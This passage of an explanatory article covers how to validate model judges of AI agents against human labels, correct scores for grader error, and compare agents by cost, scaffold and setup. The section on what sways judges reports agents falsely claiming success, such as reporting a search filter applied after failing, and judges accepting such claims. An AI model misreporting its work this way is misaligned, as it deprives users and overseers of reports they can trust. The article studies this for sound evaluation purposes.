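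Human labellers shouldn't see the grader's mark, which could sway them in doubtful cases, and ideally they shouldn't know which agent they are marking. They also need more than two labels, so that an impossible task doesn't count against the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for example, sorts recorded failures into genuine failures, false rejects, broken tasks and cases where the evidence is unclear.

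In the same study, using models reduced the number of rollouts that people had to label from 150 to 104. Two models from different companies first labelled all 150 and disagreed on 74. Two groups of people then independently labelled those 74 and another 30 on which the models had agreed. The study used the models' shared label for the remaining 46. Having people label the extra 30 was a useful precaution, because two models can agree and both be wrong.

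At least two people should label each rollout, or a good share of them, to show how consistent the labels are. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a reviewer labels rollouts before seeing the first person's labels. Seeing those labels first could sway the reviewer to agree with them.

### Correcting a score for known errors

Let $p$ be an agent's true score and $q$ the score the grader gives it. Let $s$ be the share of right results that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong results that it accepts. The observed score combines the two kinds of acceptance:

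$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for the true score gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is useful here when the same grader marks new rollouts that nobody has labelled. It isn't needed for the 1,000 rollouts above, because the table already gives their true score.

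With $s$ = 92% and $f$ = 6%, an observed score of 60% means a true score of 0.54/0.86, or about 63%. If the grader accepts 15% of a second agent's wrong results, perhaps because that agent's failures look more convincing, the same observed 60% means a true score of 0.45/0.77, or about 58%. If the second agent scored 62% instead, its true score would be about 61%, so the observed scores would put the two agents in the wrong order.

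Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a grader's errors raise the score when the true score is below $f/(1-s+f)$ and lower it when the true score is above. Below this threshold, there are so many wrong results that false accepts outnumber false rejects. The threshold is 43% for the first agent.

The corrected score is less precise than the observed one, because $s$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. If people labelled $m_1$ right results and $m_0$ wrong ones, and the grader marked $n$ new rollouts, the standard error is approximately

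$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

For the first agent, with 300 new rollouts and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected score has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the uncorrected score. The two agents' corrected scores differ by 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the errors are independent. The labels would therefore show that the tie can't be trusted, but not which agent is better.

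*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two model judges reversed the order of the models they graded. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges scored it about 12 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 22 and 33 points. The judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For one judge, $s - f$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the correction divides by that difference, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Using separate labels for each model and a different correction restored the right order but exaggerated Gemma's lead to between 13 and 15 points.

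### Why agreement can mislead

Many validation studies report raw agreement, the share of rollouts on which the grader and the human label match. When most rollouts fail, even a poor grader can have high raw agreement. If an agent succeeds on 10% of tasks, a grader that rejects everything agrees with people 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $E$ is the agreement expected when both sides keep their overall acceptance rates but mark at random, then

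$$\kappa = \frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | True score | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Accepts 50% of right results and 5% of wrong ones | 10% | 90.5% | 0.46 |
| Accepts 92% of right results and 6% of wrong ones | 50% | 93% | 0.86 |
| Accepts 92% of right results and 6% of wrong ones | 5% | 94% | 0.57 |

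Kappa shows that the grader in the first row is useless, but it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The last two rows are for the same grader, yet kappa falls from 0.86 to 0.57 while agreement rises slightly. Only $s$ and $f$ measure the grader separately from the agent's success rate, and only they can go into the correction.

Even counts of both kinds of error don't show how often a grader accepts right and wrong results, unless the number of truly successful rollouts is also known. *StructAgent* (2026) checked a model judge against 150 human labels and found 7 false accepts and 14 false rejects, which it reports as 4.7% and 9.3% of all rollouts. If 50 of the rollouts were truly successful, the judge accepted 72% of right results and 7% of wrong ones. If 100 were, it accepted 86% and 14%. Readers could calculate the actual rates from a table showing how many right and wrong results,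 according to the human labels, the judge accepted and rejected.

### WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web

Online-Mind2Web, introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), is a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people labelled every rollout by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. The paper uses these labels to test WebJudge, a model judge.

WebJudge works in three steps. A model lists the requirements in the task, then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, a model reads the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge selects screenshots because some rollouts have more than 100, too many for a judge to read at once.

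Xue and colleagues report each agent's human score, its judge score and the agreement between them, which is enough to calculate the judge's false accepts and false rejects. For OpenAI's Operator, people counted 184 successes and the judge counted 175, and they disagreed on 49 rollouts. The judge therefore made 20 false accepts and 29 false rejects. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge.

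| Agent | Human score | Judge's score | Agreement | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | 75% | 10% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 74% | 9% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 69% | 6% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 76% | 10% |
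| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 84% | 17% |

The agents are old, but the judge's pattern of errors is still instructive. The judge's score for SeeAct is within a point of the human score only because 21 false accepts almost cancelled 23 false rejects. The judge accepted between 5% and 17% of wrong results, depending on the agent, and the difference in this rate between Browser Use and Operator is more than three standard errors. Operator led Claude 3.7 by 5 points when people graded the results and by 11 when the judge did.

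Changing the judge's model also changes the scores. With GPT-4o instead of o4-mini, WebJudge gave Operator 71.8%, which is 10.5 points too high. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges, had warned that absolute scores would probably shift in this way. Error rates measured for one judge model therefore can't be applied to its replacement.

### AgentRewardBench

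*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with expert labels on 1,302 rollouts from five web benchmarks. No judge reached 70% precision, which is the share of accepted rollouts that were successful. The benchmarks' own rules had 83.8% precision but accepted only 55.9% of the successful rollouts. In one case, the rules rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because they required the park's name alone.

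Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so the two error rates are again more useful. The published scores are enough to calculate both for the WebArena portion, where the experts judged 119 of 310 rollouts successful. Xue and colleagues later ran WebJudge on the same rollouts.

| Grader on WebArena | Precision | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 79% | 54% | 9% |
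| GPT-4o judge by Lù and colleagues | 70% | 89% | 24% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73% | 82% | 19% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 81% | 58% | 8% |

WebJudge with o4-mini has the highest precision because it is strict, but it misses 42% of the successes. A developer who wants clean examples for training an agent might accept those misses. The two lenient judges are better for estimating a score if someone corrects their results, because the difference between the last two columns is larger for them.

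On 78 WebArena tasks, both automatic graders ranked two agents in the opposite order from human experts who judged the same rollouts. The experts counted 33 successes for an agent built on GPT-4o and 26 for one built on Qwen2.5-VL. The GPT-4o judge counted 39 and 41, and the official rules gave 20 and 23. With so few tasks, the experts' own ranking is uncertain, so this is only a possible reversal of the agents' true order.

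### PaperBench's JudgeEval

Some work takes so long to grade by hand that a benchmark is hardly practical without a model judge. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and an expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt. The benchmark therefore breaks the papers into 8,316 requirements. A model judge reads the ten files most relevant to each requirement and marks it as met or not.

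To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded replications of five papers by hand and called the result JudgeEval. The judge they chose, o3-mini, scored 0.83 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), while random guessing scored about 0.49. They consider o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert.

Those averages are consistent with a judge that accepts about 17% of unmet requirements. If it did so on real submissions, even an agent that met no requirements would be expected to score about 17%. But four of the six agents in the main test scored 6% or less. The judge must have been much better at rejecting their work, probably because missing code is easy to spot. Some requirements also failed automatically when an agent left out a required script.

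People wrote JudgeEval's replications from scratch or by modifying the original researchers' code. These replications may have contained many more near misses than the agents' submissions did. JudgeEval's error rates are useful for choosing between judge models, but they can't be used to correct an agent's score, which would require human labels on agents' submissions.

### Judges and programs in 2026

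In newer studies, model judges still disagree with people on some verdicts. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 rollouts of ordinary computer tasks. A model judge matched the human verdict on 95 rollouts, and a hard-coded program that read the application's exact state matched it on 113. The judge had trouble when the evidence was in a log or file not visible on the screen.

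Grading by code is sometimes less reliable than that. *SCALECUA* (2026) generates tasks together with programs to grade them, and experts agreed with the programs on 132 of 160 rollouts (82.5%). That is close to the model judge's 79% in OpenComputer, although the tasks differ.

The best judge also varies between benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 rollouts from six sets of smartphone tasks. For each set, the researchers picked the judge that did best on the other five. Its accuracy on the remaining set was between 85.7% and 94.9%, at most 4.5 points below that of the best available judge, which it matched only once. An existing judge is therefore a sensible starting point, but its accuracy on other benchmarks doesn't replace a check on the new one. Many false rejects occurred because the judge relied on the last screenshot, or because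 a real change, such as a deleted database entry, left nothing visible on screen.

### What sways a model judge

Model judges often accept an agent's account of its own work. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent found the right cereal but didn't buy it, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then reported that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the report. WebJudge ignores the agent's final message partly for this reason.

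*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false claims of success in 9,876 rollouts from τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In some parts of the benchmark, agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures. Five judges with five kinds of prompt tried to detect these false claims. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they tended to rate rollouts with confident closing language as successes. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.83. Training on labelled rollouts from the same benchmark gave it an advantage, but the comparison shows that the transcripts contained clues the judges missed.

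Judges also favour longer answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality, according to earlier research cited by Dorner and colleagues. A simple correction for length can make grading less accurate when longer answers really are better. On one dataset in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), such a correction reduced the share of the top two answers that the method identified from 58% to 52%. The same study found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again, so validation should also include having the judge mark the same answers more than once.

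A judge's preference for its own model or model family is the bias that matters most for a ranking. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) cite this preference as an example of how judges distort comparisons. Xue and colleagues expect it to be weaker when the judge looks at screenshots instead of model-written text.

The data on web agents are inconclusive about whether judges favour models from their own developer. With OpenAI's o4-mini as judge, WebJudge accepted 17% of the wrong results from OpenAI's Operator and 10% of those from Claude 3.7. This could be favouritism, but the difference is only 1.7 standard errors, and Operator's long rollouts may be harder to judge. The GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench showed no favouritism. Averaged over three benchmarks, it overstated the GPT-4o agent's score by 4 points, Claude's by 6 and Qwen's by 11.

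A fairer test uses judges from at least two companies and compares their error rates for each agent. If each judge accepts more wrong results from its own company's agent than the other judge does, favouritism is the likely cause. If both accept more from the same agent, that agent's failures are probably harder to recognise.

### When people disagree

Human labels contain mistakes too, and these limit how accurate a grader can appear. On one agent's WebArena rollouts, a second annotator agreed with the first 89.3% of the time. If the two made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong on about 5.7% of rollouts. A perfect judge would then agree with either of them about 94% of the time. A judge that agreed with the first annotator 89% of the time would do about as well as the second annotator did.

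People can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them can overstate their accuracy. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures. In one, the task asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. With 30 cases, the share of mistaken labels could be from 14% to 44%. If it is near the middle of that range, automated judges were right to reject some of the runs they appeared to have rejected wrongly.

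In the same study, automatic graders matched human labels less closely on how well an agent had worked than on whether it had achieved the result. The researchers thought this was because how well an agent worked is more subjective. Written rules for doubtful cases help, as does a third opinion on disagreements. If people still can't agree on what success means, the task needs rewriting rather than more labels.

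### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators often have people label a few rollouts and a model judge mark many more. One way to combine the two is to take the judge's average mark on the unlabelled rollouts and add the average difference (human mark minus judge mark) on the labelled ones. This removes the judge's bias for that agent. An improved version adjusts the weight given to the judge's marks, and with the best weight the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

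Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can save, as long as it is unbiased and the labelled rollouts are a random sample. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge marks, the judge can make each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many rollouts it marks. When the judge agrees with people no more often than the agent succeeds, this factor can't exceed 2. At best, then, the judge halves the number of human labels needed.

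| Judge | Agent's true score | Most that one human label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 92% of right results and 6% of wrong ones | 63% | 3.6 labels |
| Accepts 92% of right results and 6% of wrong ones | 95% | 1.5 labels |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, on Browser Use | 30% | 2.2 labels |
| WebJudge with o4-mini, on Operator | 61% | 1.8 labels |

The first two rows show why strong agents are a problem. The judge is equally good in both, but when the agent succeeds 95% of the time, many of the judge's rejections are mistakes and add little information. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on exam questions and chat answers, the factor exceeded 2 only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

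Agent benchmarks usually fall short of even these limits, because the limits assume the judge can mark an unlimited number of rollouts. Suppose a benchmark has 300 rollouts and people label 100 of them. If the judge marks the other 200, the 100 human labels are as useful as about 141 human labels alone for an agent like Operator. With the better judge in the first row, they would be as useful as 192. If an expert can label a rollout in a few minutes, it may be simpler to label all 300.

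Combining the two makes more sense when labels are very expensive, as in PaperBench, or when a developer has thousands of rollouts from one agent. The limit of 2 doesn't apply where checking a result is much easier than producing it, so a judge with a reference answer or detailed rubric may save more.

If the error rates measured on one agent also hold for others, people can save more by not labelling each new agent's results. Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it remains valid when the success rate changes, as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Fiedler considers this assumption unsafe without labels from each model to test it. WebJudge's results support Fiedler's view for agents, since the share of wrong results it accepted varied more than threefold between agents. Shared error rates may be good enough to follow successive versions of one agent during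 development, but a published ranking needs labels for every agent in it.

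## Counting costs and comparing agents at different budgets

Two agents can get the same score at very different costs. Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists two agents at 9.2% on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. OpenAI's o3 with a tool-calling scaffold cost $111.11 for the run. The smaller o4-mini with a simpler scaffold cost $1.74, about a 64th as much.

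### Pricing a rollout

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, usually at three prices. Input is the text the model reads, and output is the text it writes, including its reasoning. Cached input is text that the company has already processed for a recent request and can reuse cheaply. If $N$ is the number of tokens of each kind and $P$ is the price per million, a rollout costs

$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}P_{\text{new}} + N_{\text{cached}}P_{\text{cached}} + N_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

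Caching matters a lot for agents because a typical scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. Suppose an agent calls the model 30 times. The first prompt has 4,000 tokens, and each call adds 500 tokens of output and 1,000 tokens of tool results. The model receives 772,500 input tokens in total, but only 47,500 of them are new.

The table shows the cost of this rollout for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, using the prices in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026).

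| | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra, price per million | Cost | GPT-6.2 Astra, price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 47,500 | $10 | $0.475 | $8 | $0.380 |
| Cached input | 725,000 | $1 | $0.725 | $0.40 | $0.290 |
| Output | 15,000 | $50 | $0.750 | $40 | $0.600 |
| Total | 787,500 | | $1.950 | | $1.270 |

OpenAI cut the main prices by 20%, but this rollout becomes 35% cheaper because the price of cached input fell by 60%. Without caching, the rollout would cost $6.78 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A cost estimate based only on the total numbers of input and output tokens could therefore be wrong by a factor of five.

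Tools, machines and grading add to the cost. Suppose each rollout makes ten web searches at one cent each and uses a rented computer for half an hour at 20 cents an hour. A model judge then reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000, at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices of $2 and $10 per million. These extras add 31 cents, bringing the total to $1.58 per rollout and $474 for 300 tasks. It is best to list grading separately, because it is a cost of running the test that a customer using the agent may not have to pay.

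Tuning an agent is a one-time cost. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) tuned a question-answering agent to use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. With GPT-3.5, this cut the cost per question by 53% compared with standard tuning methods. The tuned agent became cheaper overall after about 1,350 questions, so the tuning would pay for itself in a heavily used product but not in a single run of 300 tasks.

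A benchmark can also make one kind of system look cheaper than it would be in normal use. NovelQA asks all its questions about a novel at once, so a model that reads the whole book has to process it only once. Kapoor and colleagues found that retrieving only the relevant passages cost half as much as reading the whole book on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time. Caching would narrow the second gap today if the questions came close together.

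### Why token counts belong beside dollars

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. When Kapoor and colleagues published their HAL results, o3's price had fallen by 80% since its release. HAL's published costs use prices from 24 September 2025. If developers publish token counts, anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Whether spending is measured in dollars or tokens also affects which agents look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's frontier of accuracy and dollars for one of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three. Among current models, Artificial Analysis's cost frontier consists of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but its output-token frontier has no Meta model. Meta's place on the cost frontier therefore depends on low prices.

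Token counts are also hard to compare across models, because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Developers should therefore publish the number of tokens of each kind, the dollar cost, the exact model version and the date of the prices.

### What repeated attempts can buy

An agent can raise its score just by trying again, provided it can tell when it has succeeded. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

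$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$$

An agent that stops at its first success makes 2.8 attempts per task on average. It can therefore raise its score from 30% to 83% at less than three times the cost, without any improvement to the model or scaffold.

Repeated attempts usually raise an agent's score less than they would if the attempts were independent, because some tasks are too hard for the agent however often it tries. Bjarnason and colleagues' agent reached only 52.9% with five attempts, whereas independent attempts at its single-attempt rate would have reached 88%.

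The check also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 20% of wrong ones. The agent will sometimes stop at a wrong answer, and its success rate with up to five attempts falls from 83% to 64%.

When answers can be checked accurately, extra spending can keep raising the score even after a very large number of attempts. The 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues cites results for AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its success rate rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, when success meant that any of its ten best answers was correct. A leaderboard that ignores cost would rank the million-attempt version first.

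### Simple retries on HumanEval

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether elaborate coding agents did better than simple retrying. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The problems come with example tests, and separate tests grade the final answer.

They re-ran three published agents that use test results to decide what to do next. LDB debugs a program by following its execution, Reflexion has the model write down why its code failed before trying again, and LATS explores several alternative solutions.

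The researchers compared them with three much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times, stopping once the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so that later attempts vary more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after each failure.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
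| GPT-3.5, single attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation, four models | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

These are averages over five runs. Warming matched the best agent at less than half the cost, while LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate. With older versions of the models, LATS cost $360 and scored 83.5%, while warming cost $3.88 and scored 90.6%.

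The models are now out of date, and HumanEval was too easy to show whether the elaborate methods are useful in general, because GPT-4 already solved 90% of the problems in one attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that debugging and reflection may help on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. Their main point, that a new agent's gain could come from extra attempts alone, still holds. They knew of no paper that had compared its own agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval. To rule out extra attempts as the explanation, developers should compare a new agent with a simple retrying agent that has the same model and budget.

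### A Pareto frontier worked by hand

The Pareto frontier shows which agents are worth considering at each price. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* tests general-purpose agents on six benchmarks using the Exgentic framework, and reports their average success rate and cost per task. The post introducing it gives these top five entries, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Scaffold | Model | Cost per task | Success |
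|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | $0.66 | 62% |
| ReAct + Shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | $3.78 | 62% |
| Smolagents | Claude Opus 4.5 | $4.39 | 66% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | $8.03 | 67% |
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | $8.54 | 73% |

An agent is on the frontier if it has a higher success rate than every cheaper agent. This excludes only the second of the five agents, which costs almost six times as much as the first for the same success rate.

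The next step is to take the convex hull, which allows for mixing agents. Someone with many tasks could send some of them, chosen at random, to the cheapest agent and the rest to the most accurate one. The possible mixtures form a straight line between the two agents on a graph of success against cost:

$$\text{success} = 62 + \frac{73-62}{8.54-0.66}\,(\text{cost} - 0.66)$$

At Smolagents' price of $4.39, the line gives 67.2%, compared with Smolagents' 66%. At Claude Code's $8.03, it gives 72.3%, compared with Claude Code's 67%. Both agents fall below the line, so only the Gemini agent and OpenAI Solo remain. A buyer who wanted 66% could get it for $3.53 per task by sending 36% of tasks to OpenAI Solo and the rest to the Gemini agent.

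The choice between these two depends on how much a failure costs the buyer. OpenAI Solo costs $7.88 more per task and prevents 11 failures in every 100 tasks, so it is worth the extra money if a failure costs more than about $72. Smolagents and Claude Code would not be the best choice however much a failure costs.

HAL's frontiers also include the point where cost and accuracy are both zero, because a buyer can always choose not to use an agent. Including this point can keep a very cheap but weak agent off the frontier. For example, an agent that solved 5% of tasks at 10 cents per task would fall below the line from zero to the Gemini agent. That line is at 9.4% accuracy for the same price.

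The method treats small differences in accuracy as real. On HumanEval, LDB's 0.1-point lead over warming would put it on the frontier even though it costs 2.6 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues therefore look for significant differences when they interpret a frontier. Mixing agents makes sense only for a buyer with many tasks, since someone with a single important task has to choose one agent.

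### HAL's design and cost results

Developers often test their agents with different scaffolds, tools and settings, which makes published costs hard to compare. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues used the same software to run nine models on nine benchmarks, which covered coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. On some benchmarks, they tested more than one scaffold so they could vary the scaffold separately from the model.

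The software recorded every model call and calculated its cost. It ran rollouts on hundreds of machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The study's 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000. Before the study, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold. The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the team has paused adding new models, so most of its results are for models from 2025.

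Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model tested, was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. The team left Opus 4.1 out of one web benchmark to save money. On average, less than a third of the models tested were on a benchmark's frontier.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven of the nine benchmarks. It cost $0.10 per million input tokens, so it could qualify even with low accuracy, as long as nothing else was as cheap. A buyer who needs a certain success rate should first discard every agent below it.

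In 21 of 36 comparisons across four models, high reasoning effort gave the same accuracy as low or no reasoning, or lower. The paper's abstract says that higher reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but that count includes ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, the comparisons that weren't ties would split about evenly, so 21 of 36 is weak evidence that it does harm. It is better evidence against assuming that a higher setting is worth its price. For the Claude models, "high" also meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens.

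### The same model in a different scaffold

An agent's scaffold can change both its cost and its accuracy. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use scored 40.0% for $1,577, about nine times as much. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of scaffold effects, but the two agents also use different models at different prices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

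In the Exgentic results, the top five entries cost from $0.66 to $8.54 per task, a 13-fold range. Among the four that use Claude Opus 4.5, costs vary 2.3-fold and success rates range from 62% to 73%. Much of the difference in cost among the top five therefore comes from the model. Cost also depends partly on how agents fail, because failed runs in these experiments cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones.

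Token counts also vary widely between scaffolds. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) compared four scaffolds on financial work in which agents could learn from earlier tasks. The scaffolds used between about 218,000 and 765,000 tokens per task, with final scores between 83.3 and 91.7. Letta had the highest score, Codex improved most through experience, and GenericAgent was the cheapest.

The largest well-documented effect comes from CORE-Bench Hard. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and 78% with Claude Code. Both scores came from the automatic grader, before anyone corrected its errors.

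| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

On 45 tasks, the 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. For Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent was better by almost 10 points, but that is only about one standard error. The evidence that Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that the best scaffold depends on the model.

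The better scaffold could also cost less. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 cost $87 for the run, while the previous best agent, CORE-Agent with Opus 4.1, cost $412 and scored 51.1%. The researchers are unsure why Claude Code helped so much. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with it, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have hindered stronger models.

Scaffolds designed for one benchmark can also be more accurate on it than general-purpose ones. Kapoor and colleagues compared CORE-Agent with a general-purpose scaffold and found CORE-Agent more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. Anyone publishing a score should therefore name the scaffold and its version, because readers may otherwise credit the model with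 a gain that came from the scaffold.

### ARC Prize and the price of a puzzle

ARC Prize has reported cost alongside accuracy since it tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at a total cost of $2,680, or about $27 per puzzle. OpenAI also had ARC Prize test o3 with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, which took 172 times as much computing.

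Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives a new estimate of about $200 per puzzle for the cheaper run, based on the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. ARC Prize had also published the run's token count, which is 33.5 million whichever price is right.

ARC Prize's Kaggle competition controls spending by limiting the computing that entries can use, so a team cannot win just by buying more attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

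ARC-AGI-3, the version with interactive games, shows how much a score can depend on the test setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter setup uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations.

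| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard setup | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

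In both setups, runs with maximum reasoning cost less than runs with no reasoning. An agent that thinks more at each step may need fewer steps, so a setting that uses fewer tokens per call can use more in total. Of the 12 runs across both setups, only the maximum-effort and high-effort runs with the adapter are on the frontier.

The adapter made a bigger difference than the reasoning setting. Even with no reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people then compared this with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard setup. A fair comparison would have used Astra's 62.7%.

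GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It gained 7.6 points over GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup and 0.1 points with the adapted one. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100% with GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% would have made the improvement look about five times as large as it was with the standard setup.

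Both scores are useful. The standard setup compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a customer could achieve with the features OpenAI provides. ARC Prize now reports the two separately.

These costs are harder to compare with human ones. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses. It also estimates that the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents per game if bought as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so whether an agent is cheaper than a person depends on what the comparison counts.

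### Do dollars belong in a scientific comparison?

There is a good case for leaving dollar costs out of some comparisons. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) distinguish two purposes, one of which is to find out whether a new training method works. A researcher doing this needs a measurement that will still be comparable next year. Dollar costs change over time, and a large company may be able to charge less than a small one for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model. For this purpose, Kapoor and colleagues think it reasonable to control for the amount of computing used in training instead.

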